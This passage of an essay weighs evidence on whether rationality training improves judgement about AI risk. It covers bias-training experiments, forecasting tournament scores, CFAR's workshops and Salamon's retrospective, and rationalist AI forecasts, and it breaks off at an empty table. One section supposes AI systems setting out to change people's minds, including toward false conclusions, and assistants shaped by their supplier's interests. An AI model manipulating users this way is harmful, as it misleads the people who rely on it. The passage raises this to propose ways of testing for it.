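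Because students chose their own training sessions, the keener or more careful ones may have signed up for the earlier dates. The trained students did score slightly higher on the test of questioning obvious answers, but Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found a benefit. They also looked separately at the 94 students who had played the game within three days before or after doing the case. If the gap came from differences between early and late volunteers, it should have shrunk in this group, whose members should have been more alike. Instead it grew, with 48% of the trained students choosing to race against 73% of the others. With so few students, though, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 42 percentage points.

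It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Among the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks before the case, 63% chose to race. That is nine points lower than among the untrained students, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The experiment also had only one case, in which the cautious choice was correct. A second case, in which the team should have raced, would have shown whether the game made students more accurate or just more hesitant. The trained students were less confident in whatever they chose, which fits either explanation.

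Korteling and colleagues considered this the only one of the 12 papers that had properly tested transfer. They said the training had transferred in about 19% of the students, which they thought too few to count as substantial. The true share is smaller, since 19% is the relative fall. They also suspected that the students had learned a "trick", looking for evidence against whatever idea they were testing, and that the general tendency to favour one's own beliefs remained. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training would substantially improve people's real-life decisions.

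That conclusion is fair, but a trick can be worth learning. The engineers of a new AI system face something like the racing case when a deadline is close and the record of past failures looks inconclusive. It would help if one of them habitually asked for the other graph. But the trick would not tell them what to do if nobody had collected the data, which would often be the case with a system unlike any earlier one.

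### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a better test of judgement than a questionnaire, because forecasts can be checked against events. In 2011 IARPA began a tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world politics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years. All the forecasters had a university degree, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. They therefore resembled the intelligent, educated people whom Scott Alexander expected to gain little from further training.

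The forecasters gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and could change their answers until the question closed. In the first year, some of them were randomly assigned to a 45-minute online lesson in probability. It taught them to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. For a question about a prime minister in trouble, they would find out how often prime ministers in similar trouble had lost office within a few months before considering the details. The lesson also covered averaging several estimates and guarding against overconfidence. Another group had a lesson on imagining different ways the future might go.

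The project scored everyone with the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all the possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score that counting only the gap for "yes" would. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Moving from 50% to 90% lowers the score by 0.48 if the event happens and raises it by 1.12 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score only if such events happen more than 70% of the time.

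The project repeated the comparison for four years, improving the lesson as it went but never making it longer than an hour. These are the average scores of people who worked alone:

| Year | Untrained | Trained in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Training helped every year, and the benefit lasted throughout each round of eight to ten months. This is the best evidence that a short lesson can improve the judgement of people who are already able and well educated. The improvement is modest in absolute terms. On yes-or-no questions, a person could score 0.42 by always giving a 54% chance to the outcome that occurred, and 0.38 by giving it 56%.

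These averages have a weakness because they cover only people who answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, that left 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 who had taken the probability lesson, although the project had randomly assigned people to groups averaging 177. If the weaker trained forecasters were more likely to lose interest, the averages exaggerate the benefit of training. Dropout cannot explain the whole benefit, however, because Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their own analysis and also found that training helped.

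They found that training improved both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often a forecaster is right, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration but no resolution, and their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Even the tournament's forecasters were overconfident at the extreme. When they said early on that they were certain, they were right only about 70% of the time.

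Other changes helped more than training. In the second year some people forecast in teams of up to 15, sharing news and criticising one another's reasons. The project also took the 60 most accurate forecasters of the first year, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of their own. The table gives average scores from the middle two weeks of each question. Its last column shows the probability a person would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

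| Group, second year | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 | 56% |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 58% |
| In a team, untrained | 0.32 | 60% |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 | 63% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 69% |

Training lowered the score by 0.03 for people working alone, while joining a team lowered it by 0.07. The teams also received some instruction in how to explain a forecast and criticise a colleague's. The superforecasters were far ahead of everyone else, but nobody can say how much of their lead came from talent, working with one another, or effort. They made an average of 7.8 predictions on each question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Still, the result favours the view that someone who needs good judgement about AI should look for people who already have it and put them together, and should treat training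 as an extra that takes only an hour.

How far these results apply to AI risk is also uncertain. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores and learn from them. Later versions of the lesson added a section on political reasoning, which made no detectable difference. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which parts of the lesson they had used in each forecast, and only the use of a reference class was clearly associated with greater accuracy. But someone predicting whether advanced AI will kill everyone has no obvious reference class. One person might compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and another with cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one. The choice of comparison nearly settles the answer, and a lesson on reference classes provides no method for making that choice.

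Mellers and colleagues describe a case where this kind of reasoning went wrong. They had asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started from how often such clashes happened, estimated about 20%, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the question as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise proves little, since a forecaster who says 15% should expect to be surprised about one time in seven. After human extinction, though, there would be no later forecasts to make up for the error.

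### Whether able people see their own biases

The tournament provides no evidence that the best reasoners gain more from training, although Anna Salamon expected them to gain most from further improvement. In the first year, people who did better on tests of mental ability benefited slightly less from training, perhaps because they had less room to improve. In the other three years, ability made no detectable difference to how much training helped.

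Able people may also feel less need to be taught. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) had people read short descriptions of biases and rate how prone they and the average person were to each. Nearly everyone shows a bias blind spot on such a test, rating themselves as less biased than average, and the blind spot was larger among people with higher scores on a university entrance exam. West and his colleagues wrote that abler people are less prone to most biases, but no better at noticing the ones they have. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, points out that Jonah Lehrer misread the study when he reported it in The New Yorker under the headline "Why smart people are stupid".

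Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, repeated the test in two experiments with 1,057 people. Both times the correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was 0.20, so ability accounts for about 4% of the variation. One possible explanation is that more able people correctly see themselves as less biased than average. In the second experiment, they did show less bias on three of the six problems. But with one exception, people who thought they were unusually resistant to a particular bias were no more resistant to it than anyone else.

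Mandel and colleagues suspected that part of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask the question. Participants read that most people have a certain bias and are then asked how biased the average person is, so they may agree out of politeness. They are told nothing about themselves, which leaves them freer in rating their own bias. If this explanation is right, people's ratings of themselves should vary more than their ratings of others, and they did.

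Despite these doubts, an intelligent rationalist who has read a lot about bias and feels less biased than other people should put little trust in that feeling. The detective game reduced the blind spot, and the reduction lasted at least eight weeks. But people can improve their scores just by learning that the modest answer is the right one, which is easier than noticing their own mistakes.

### Whether a second hour helps

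Alexander and his opponents mostly disagree about what happens after the first lessons, and the experiments provide less evidence about that. Several of the papers that Korteling and colleagues reviewed did compare one session of a game with two. Bessarabova and colleagues found that people who played twice had a smaller bias blind spot immediately afterwards, but eight weeks later they did no better than people who had played once. Clegg and colleagues found that a second session helped people retain their improvement in confirmation bias but did not help with two other biases. In another experiment by the same team, the second session made no difference at first but helped after 12 weeks. Veinott and colleagues found no benefit from repetition.

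Dunbar and colleagues also varied the length of the sessions. In one experiment, it didn't matter whether people played for 30 minutes or 60. In the next, playing longer reduced confirmation bias further but had no effect on the fundamental attribution error. Together, these results suggest that a second session sometimes helps people keep what they learned in the first, but adds much less than the first did.

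The forecasting tournament provides a rougher comparison. Returning forecasters stayed in the same group, so some of the trained forecasters already had a year of training and practice. In the second year, these veterans did slightly better than newly trained forecasters, scoring 0.34 against 0.35 (lower is better). In the third year they did slightly worse, scoring 0.33 against 0.32. Forecasters were not randomly assigned to return, and some of the third year's newcomers had already forecast for rival teams, which makes the veterans look worse by comparison. Still, these scores show no sign of increasing returns.

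All this fits Alexander's prediction that the gains come early, although he was comparing the first and second years of study, and these experiments compare the first and second hours. They do not rule out badger's suggestion that the large gains come after thousands of hours, because no participant trained for nearly that long. The closest evidence comes from university courses. According to Morewedge and colleagues, courses in statistics and graduate training in psychology or medicine make people more likely to use statistics and logic on everyday problems. Students choose their own courses, so some of the difference may be due to who signs up. The finding also fits Alexander's view that a statistics course taught the useful parts of rationality with less fuss.

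An advocate of training could draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same figures. One hour of training improved forecasts by about a tenth, even among graduates who had already spent some 16 years in education, which suggests that schools and universities leave out something valuable and easy to teach. If ten different hours each removed a tenth of the remaining error, a score of 0.42 would fall to 0.15. Nobody has shown that ten such hours exist, and the project's own attempts to add to its lesson did not make it more effective. A trial could test the idea cheaply by randomly assigning people to one, ten or a hundred hours of training and following them for a year or more.

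### AI assistants and AI persuasion

When the tournament ended in 2015, the alternative to training was forecasting without it. Now people can also ask an AI system for help. In 2026 a donor to CFAR suggested that rationality would increasingly mean people making decisions together with AI tools, rather than relying on human technique alone. The donor had found these tools very good at rough numerical estimates.

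An AI assistant can do much of what the project taught in its 45 minutes, such as finding similar past cases, working out how often they ended a certain way, and averaging several estimates. The user does not have to remember the lesson for months or have the willpower to apply it. For a routine forecast, learning to use an assistant well may therefore be worth more than learning to forecast without one.

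An assistant is less help to people who don't realise they have something to ask. The students who chose to race had both graphs and could have compared them at any time. If a manager who wants to go ahead asks an assistant for the case in favour, the manager will probably get a good one. Training might therefore be useful mainly for teaching people to ask for the case against. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning forecasters to receive training, an assistant, both or neither. If people with both did no better than people with only the assistant, the training would be redundant.

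AI risk is a special case because people need to judge, among other things, how far to trust AI. Someone who relies on an assistant to decide whether AI systems are safe has already assumed part of the answer. The company that supplies the assistant also has an interest in what the assistant tells people about the company's products. People therefore need some ability to check the reasoning on these questions themselves, even if an assistant would do better on most others.

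People may also have to resist AI systems that set out to change their minds. The experiments on games, videos and forecasting did not measure whether trained people are harder to persuade, so they provide no evidence that training protects anyone from a persuasive AI. Training might help when the persuasion is open, because people then know to look for what has been left out. It might also make people easier to persuade, because it teaches them to take good arguments seriously and to change their minds when the evidence changes. Showing that training makes people more stubborn would not be enough, because the AI will sometimes be right. A useful experiment would have the AI argue for true conclusions with some people and false ones with others, and check whether training helped them tell the difference.

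## What the Center for Applied Rationality tried and what its staff concluded

The controlled experiments tested lessons of an hour or two, whereas CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, a post that accompanied a fundraising appeal in late 2025, Anna Salamon put total attendance at about 1,900, counting people again each time they returned. The usual fee was $3,900.

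Most of the donations in those years came from people worried about AI. Effective altruists also paid a good share of the workshop fees, having heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good. CFAR is therefore the longest-running test of rationality training as a response to AI risk, although according to Salamon, the donors worried about AI gave mainly because CFAR recruited staff for MIRI.

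Sources differ on when the old workshops ended. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced in September 2025 that workshops would resume, and in it Salamon described about five years of hibernation. But CFAR lists four workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, its first full workshops since the pandemic lockdowns, and no others until November 2025. So the regular programme stopped in 2020, and the last of the older workshops took place in 2022.

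### What happens at a workshop

A workshop lasts four and a half days. About 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers live together, usually in one large house with shared bedrooms. *CFAR Workshop in Hindsight* describes similar workshops before the pandemic, with about 30 guests and 10 instructors. Salamon likes this length because people spend the first two days getting used to one another, which leaves more than two days for serious conversation.

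*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, written by a guest, describes a workshop near Austin, Texas, with about six hours of classes a day and six to ten students in each class. In the classes this guest liked most, an instructor gave practical examples for 20 minutes and the students then practised in pairs for 40. Guests also met in threes to talk about problems in their lives, and some cried.

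CFAR puts practice before reading, and its handbook tentatively advises people not to read it before they come to a workshop (CFAR, 2021). *Retrospective on teaching rationality workshops*, written by someone who has taught the same kind of material, agrees that people learn it best by doing it in a structured setting.

### Three techniques

A trigger-action plan attaches a small action to something that will happen anyway. The person chooses a goal, a trigger and an action, then mentally rehearses the sequence, ideally ten times. Someone who wants more exercise might plan to look towards the stairs when they feel the metal handle of the office door. *Trigger-Action Planning*, a chapter of the handbook, recommends the feel of the handle because it is harder to miss than a vague trigger such as going inside. CFAR used to tell people to plan to climb the stairs, not just look at them, but changed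 its advice after follow-ups showed that participants had often taught themselves to feel guilty in the lift instead.

One reader had used this technique to challenge Scott Alexander's claim that simple methods for getting what one wants would have been found long ago. Psychologists have studied the technique thoroughly. A review of 94 experiments with 8,461 people found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with such a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. These experiments are a good reason to make such plans, but a much weaker reason to spend four days at a retreat, because a plan takes about a minute to make and anyone can learn how from a page of instructions.

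CFAR calls the intuitive sense of what will happen next the "inner simulator". It lets people catch a falling pen without calculating its path. The handbook chapter *Murphyjitsu* explains how to use it to improve a plan. The planner lists concrete steps and deadlines, then imagines hearing, months later, that the plan has failed. If the news would not be a shock, the planner asks what went wrong, takes the explanation that comes to mind, and changes the plan to prevent it. The planner repeats this until failure would be a shock.

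People do need help of this kind. In one experiment, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average estimate was 49 days, but they took an average of 56. Other experimenters found that people think of more ways an event could happen if they imagine it already has. Nobody has formally tested the whole procedure, though. The chapter also warns that the inner simulator produces confident answers even about unfamiliar situations, as when a driver skids on ice for the first time and slams on the brakes. It should therefore work well for planning a research project but badly for judging what a superintelligent machine would do.

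Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. Suppose Maria wants the council to close a shopping street to cars and Tom does not. They first agree on what they are arguing about, such as which street and for how long. Each then looks for cruxes. Maria expects the shops to gain customers and would give up the idea if she thought they would lose them. Tom expects the shops to lose customers and would support the closure if he were wrong. They have found a double crux, and can check what happened to shops on similar streets. If Maria would want the street closed anyway for cleaner air, the effect on shops is a crux only for Tom, and they have to keep looking.

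In *Comment reply*, posted in the discussion under her retrospective on CFAR, Salamon describes a companion exercise called anti-crux, in which two people list what they will both still believe whichever of them is right. It helps when an argument becomes upsetting. The guest at Austin already knew the theory of cruxes but found it much more useful to practise face to face with someone.

### What participants reported a year later

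CFAR surveyed people who attended its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Keys (2015), a CFAR research associate, reported the results in *2015 Longitudinal Study*. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Their average age was 27.

The effect size in the table is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the pre-workshop scores. The last column shows where the average participant's score a year later would have ranked among the group's pre-workshop scores.

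| Measure | Effect size | Equivalent percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Planning projects well and finishing them | 0.45 | 67th |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | 66th |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | 64th |
| How often they find a new technique that helps | 0.34 | 63rd |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 59th |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | 0.17 | 57th |
| Satisfaction with friendships and social life | 0.11 (may be chance) | 54th |
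| Income | 0.05 (may be chance) | 52nd |

These results are self-reported, and Keys had particular doubts about the two largest improvements. The workshops teach that it is good to plan for obstacles and use one's emotions, so participants may only have learned which answers sound better.

The survey also contained a few tests of reasoning, which are more relevant to AI risk. In one, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Half the participants answered this before their workshop and half afterwards, so that nobody saw it twice. Of those who answered before, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those who answered afterwards. With about 60 people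 in each group, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

The tests of calibration, anchoring and framing were even less informative, because participants showed no clear bias on them to begin with. Keys also wrote that the study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs or their effect on the world, both of which CFAR hoped to improve. CFAR's main study therefore provides some evidence that participants felt more effective, but hardly any about whether they reasoned better.

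About a third of the participants never answered the second survey, and they may have benefited less than those who did. If none of them changed, the real effects would be 69% of those in the table. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because when CFAR followed up with participants from the two most recent workshops until 88% had answered, their average improvement was about the same as in the whole sample.

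The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The guest at Austin had been impressed that the effect on satisfaction with work, 0.36, was larger than the effect of antidepressants, which the guest put at about 0.3. A reader pointed out that the antidepressant figure is the improvement over a placebo, on which many patients also get better. Without a control group, CFAR could not make a similar subtraction from its own figure. The guest accepted the correction.

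Keys argued that people in their twenties don't usually become happier as they get older, and that their conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year, compared with the 0.24 he found. But people who pay for a self-improvement retreat may be unusually determined to improve, or may sign up when life is going badly and is likely to get better anyway. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. The five who replied gave guesses that averaged near the middle, which is weak evidence. The share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58% to 67% over the year. The workshop may have contributed, but single people of 27 often find partners without attending one.

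CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, admitting 15 applicants at random and using 17 others as a control group. A year later, attendees showed no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise, but they scored higher on brief measures of emotional stability and of confidence in their ability to solve problems. Keys warned that such results could be flukes, since the trial was small and measured many things. A simple comparison of groups this small would reliably detect only benefits of about one standard deviation or more, which is over twice the largest improvement in the later study. The trial is therefore good evidence against very large benefits but almost no evidence about modest ones. CFAR decided against random admission for the later study because it would have had to find people who wanted to come and then turn them away for a year.

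### Why Salamon thinks CFAR fell short

In her retrospective, Salamon wrote that CFAR "got less far" than one might have hoped in developing an art of rationality that helps people make progress on problems such as AI risk. She presented her explanations for this as personal guesswork and had not consulted most of her former colleagues.

One difficulty is that people who change how they think also change the faculties they would use to judge the result. Salamon had heard from several adults who, as children with an angry parent, had decided never to be angry themselves and ended up cut off from their own anger. The decision was understandable for a child, and the damage was hard for them to see. She thinks adults face many similar questions, such as whether it is wise to train themselves out of moods that interfere with work.

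People's motives made such mistakes more likely. Guests wanted to belong or to impress the teachers, and the teachers wanted influence. Many guests also wanted to get rid of the slumps that interrupted their work. Salamon suspects slumps are sometimes useful because they give people a chance to notice that a plan is wrong.

Better feedback might have corrected these errors, but CFAR kept a class largely because the staff believed in it, participants liked it, and participants changed in ways the staff approved of. It did too little to check whether a class helped anyone solve a difficult problem elsewhere. Salamon now wishes CFAR had tried harder to check this, and cites Yudkowsky's rule that teachers of rationality should first have succeeded at something else. The rule might have excluded some good teachers, as Alexander feared, but CFAR could not identify the good teachers without an outside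 test.

Salamon had hoped that guests' own goals would provide the test. Many of them wanted better careers or relationships, or to speak well in public. She came to think that people can often feel they are making progress on such goals by getting better at persuading others, or themselves. Mathematics, programming and carpentry are better tests because, for example, a badly built shelf will fall down even if its builder feels confident.

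Salamon had also expected AI risk to keep the teaching honest, because people who cared about human survival would want techniques that worked. But nobody could find out in time whether a class was making AI safer, while CFAR could quickly find out whether a guest was thinking of a career in AI safety or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. She believes that she and others gradually adjusted their teaching to produce those results. One donor had feared something close to this when CFAR announced its focus on AI safety in 2016.

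From 2018 to 2020 CFAR ran workshops called "AI risk for computer scientists", partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI was keeping some of its research secret, so Salamon wanted guests to judge the research by how well MIRI's people thought. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet when her opinions differed from MIRI's. She told herself she was showing the guests true evidence, but in hindsight she thinks she chose what to show because she wanted them to trust her. The guests saw a selected sample of her thinking that left out what they needed to judge it.

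Feedback was better when CFAR worked with MIRI's researchers, who could sometimes see whether a technique advanced their research. One technique that gained credibility this way was Focusing, the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's method for putting into words a vague sense that something is wrong. Salamon found some of these programmes fruitful, which suggests that her diagnosis is at least partly right.

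### The case of internal double crux

Salamon's clearest example is internal double crux, a technique of her own that adapts double crux for one person who is divided. Someone may accept an argument that AI is dangerous and yet not expect anything bad to happen. In the exercise, the person holds a conversation between these two sides, asking whether the danger is real and even whether words like "AI" refer to anything definite. The aim is to combine their abstract knowledge and gut expectations into a view that both sides can accept.

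Salamon got the idea partly from how people read mathematics. A reader may check a proof, agree that the theorem is true, and still not see why it has to be. Good readers question themselves, back and forth, until the reason becomes obvious. Salamon hoped to help people think this way about AI, and she took many people through a 90-minute session on AI risk.

CFAR featured the technique prominently in its workshops for computer scientists and in a summer programme for MIRI. Salamon says a significant reason was that it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She now thinks that in practice it often let the more verbal part of a person's mind overpower the less verbal part, even when the verbal part was wrong.

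Salamon describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety and was worried about going back. After a session of internal double crux with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried. He returned to the work, and about a year later he burnt out badly again. His reluctance had contained information he needed. Salamon has several similar stories about other people and subjects. She concluded that the technique often helped people convince themselves of things they had some other motive to believe.

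Bob might have burnt out again even without the session, and Salamon doesn't say how many people the technique helped. But her criticism is more credible because she invented the technique and had reason to defend it. CFAR could also have spotted the technique's danger without waiting a year to see what happened to Bob. If an exercise would convince most people that AI is dangerous whether or not it is, their agreement afterwards is not evidence that AI is dangerous. CFAR could have recorded people's opinions before and after each session. It could also have tried the exercise on questions to which the staff already knew the answer, to check whether it led people away from false beliefs as readily as towards true ones, as it should.

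### Diminishing returns or an untested method

If a few days of training could make capable people dramatically better at solving hard problems, someone should have noticed within eight years, even without careful statistics. Salamon herself says the curriculum did not lead to "superpowers". That counts heavily against the more ambitious hopes of 2009, and Alexander would have expected this result.

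It is much weaker evidence about modest gains, or about whether returns diminish. To measure diminishing returns, CFAR would have had to give similar people different amounts of training and compare them. Keys provides only a hint. His participants answered the second survey six to nineteen months after the first, and those who waited longer had not improved more. This fits Alexander's view that the gains come early, but such a survey would also miss gains as small as the 3% or so a year that Jacob Falkovich forecast.

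One of CFAR's instructors expects training to have increasing returns for some people. The guest at Austin remembered the instructor having little hope of taking someone from no skills to all 19, but more hope of finding people who have 17 and teaching them the last two, which differ from person to person. The guest thought the workshop had taught them at least two of the four skills they had been missing. If the instructor is right, class averages could hide large benefits to a few people, and a trial would have to identify those people in advance.

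Readers of Salamon's retrospective offered other explanations. One thought CFAR had got quite far and blamed some of its troubles on Berkeley, where it was easier to raise money and gain influence than to find out whether an idea worked. Another thought training might take ten years to show results, or that finding the right people mattered more than teaching them.

A further comment explains why testing techniques one at a time could mislead. People are prone to the planning fallacy, but they also tend to give too little weight to distant rewards, and these errors can partly cancel out. Someone who cares too little about a reward five years away may still start a worthwhile project because they think it will take only two years. If a class corrects only their optimism, they never start. The class would pass a calibration test even though it made the student's decisions worse.

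Salamon still claims some benefits for CFAR, mostly of a different kind. Many guests told her they had made their first real friends since university through a workshop. Others moved to the Bay Area, joined MIRI, or helped found the Future of Life Institute. She also credits CFAR with spreading useful habits of conversation among effective altruists, although she isn't sure whether its effect there was good or bad.

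The friendships sound convincing, but Keys found no clear change in guests' satisfaction with their social lives or in the number of people they could confide in. A few guests may have gained a great deal while the average hardly changed. It is harder to credit CFAR with the careers, since people already drawn to AI safety were more likely to attend. If guests benefited mainly from meeting one another, a conference might do as much good for less money. The guest at Austin suggested comparing CFAR's guests with people who go to other rationalist gatherings. That would be a better test than anything CFAR has published, especially if it measured judgement as well as satisfaction.

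### The relaunch and Duncan Sabien's objection

After a small trial at a summer camp in June 2025, CFAR held full workshops in California in November and near Austin in January 2026. About two-thirds of the material was old. Much of the rest was meant to help people apply techniques without overriding parts of themselves that they don't understand. In the most popular activity in November, guests took turns working on a problem of their choice for about ten minutes while a partner helped in whatever way they asked. At the Austin workshop, a guest who tried this activity with instructors saved about 20 hours on a research problem, but thought the same advice was probably available elsewhere.

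Salamon also asked people to call the organisation "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because "the" implied that it was the only one. Readers complained that this was ungrammatical, and she soon told them to do it only when it was easy.

Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who had written the handbook, objected much more seriously. He replied to the September announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He thought guests at a retreat were vulnerable because they spend days questioning their goals and habits among instructors of higher status, and he did not trust some of the staff to look after them. He said he had seen certain staff members put other aims, often undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests, and he doubted assurances that they had changed.

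Salamon disagreed. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She accepted that CFAR had distorted how people thought in groups, but denied that it had neglected basic honesty or participants' welfare. She admitted that she had harmed some people, mostly outside the ordinary workshops, by trying to reason with parts of their minds that could not cope with the pressure. Many of them already feared that their lives would not matter unless they worked on AI safety. In her announcement, she had advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come.

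A former staff member who had worked on the recruitment workshops for MIRI supported her, but described the workshops as strange. Guests knew they were in a long job interview. They also spent about a quarter of the time on Circling, an exercise in which people talk openly about how they are experiencing one another. Staff might have deeply personal conversations with a guest for days, then decide fairly quickly that the guest was not good enough. The former staff member knew of no case in which CFAR had exploited or mistreated a guest.

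Sabien gave no details, saying he was not free to. One reader complained that this left CFAR with nothing specific to answer, and the lack of detail also leaves outsiders unable to tell who is right. Praise from satisfied guests does not refute him, because he thought that more than 95% of guests had no such problem, and the rest of the 1,900 could still number nearly 95. Outsiders would learn more from confidential interviews with a random sample of former guests, conducted by someone independent of CFAR, than from further testimonials.

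### Training without a promised benefit for AI

CFAR no longer justifies its work by its possible effects on AI. In the fundraising post, Salamon wrote that CFAR was "not backchained" from recruiting people to AI safety or from any other outcome for AI, meaning that it does not choose its activities by working backwards from such a goal. She said her own motives were still partly connected with AI, in a complicated way.

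Salamon made the change because of what had happened before 2020. She had been frightened about AI all the time, and had paid most attention to guests who might work on it, give money or spread the movement's ideas. Staff worked more than 60 hours a week for benefits they would never be able to observe. Now the teachers work part-time, and Salamon wants staff and guests to continue only if they can see that it is doing them good. This should give CFAR quicker and more honest feedback. It also means that any benefit for AI safety would be a by-product, which nobody at CFAR is trying to measure.

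Salamon discouraged donors who want a proven way to turn money into lives saved, so CFAR is not claiming to be a better use of money than technical research or lobbying. A donor concerned only with AI risk would need some other reason to choose it. Salamon has not said, however, that better reasoning is useless against AI risk.

Money is harder to raise without that claim. The November workshop lost about $28,400. At the time of the appeal, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and Salamon estimated that it needed another $200,000 to get comfortably through 2026. She planned to close CFAR if it could not survive without its old promises. In a later update, CFAR reported that it had fallen short of its fundraising goal but was continuing. Earlier in 2025, it had received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor.

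Salamon had expected to hold about four workshops in 2026. After the one in January, CFAR scheduled the next for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. The announcement, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, did not mention AI and said the organisers wanted the workshop to feel like a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

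## Whether rationalists have judged AI better than others

CFAR's surveys included few questions about how well its participants judged AI. But rationalists have been making public predictions about AI for 25 years, and some can now be checked. If better reasoners judge AI better, these predictions should have been more accurate than other people's.

### An early warning and its errors

Yudkowsky was worried about superhuman AI by about 2001, and he described the danger in an academic book in 2008, when few academics took it seriously. Geoffrey Hinton did not start warning the public until 2023. The best evidence for the rationalist movement's way of thinking is that it reached this conclusion so long before most experts.

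AI researchers also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. These researchers knew far more about AI than most readers of LessWrong, yet their median estimate was still off by decades. Todd, an effective altruist who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, also did badly on this question, having put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

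Yudkowsky expected powerful AI long before most people did, but he was wrong about how people would build it. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he argued that a small team might find a few key insights and build a machine that rapidly improved itself far beyond human level. Hanson expected progress to be slower and to come from many places. The leading systems have come from several rival companies, which spend billions of dollars training ever larger neural networks. MIRI worked for years on how to design a mind with safe goals, whereas today's companies train a network on vast amounts of text and then try to train good behaviour into it.

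A defender can reply that the warning still holds despite these errors, since a machine whose goals nobody can inspect is no safer than one whose goals somebody wrote badly. That is reasonable, but it makes the warning harder to test, because neither way of building AI would count against it. The errors also matter because the pace of AI progress affects how much people can learn in time. Researchers have now studied several generations of weaker AI systems, as Paul Christiano expected. They would not have had that chance if one small team had made a sudden leap.

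### How "AI 2027" has scored

The movement's most detailed predictions come from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who wrote for LessWrong. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". He foresaw chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, training runs costing over $100 million, and American limits on chip exports to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his errors. He expected the export limits in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that his technical forecasts held up while most of the political and cultural ones did not.

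OpenAI later hired Kokotajlo. He had left the company by April 2025, when he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future with many dates and numbers. Co-author Eli Lifland was the top-ranked forecaster in a programme run by the think tank RAND. Thomas Larsen had done research at MIRI, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The story follows a fictional company whose AI takes over more and more of the company's research. During 2027 the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task.

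Many of the earlier predictions could be checked by late 2026. Revenue in the table is what the leading company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Date in the story | Prediction | What happened |
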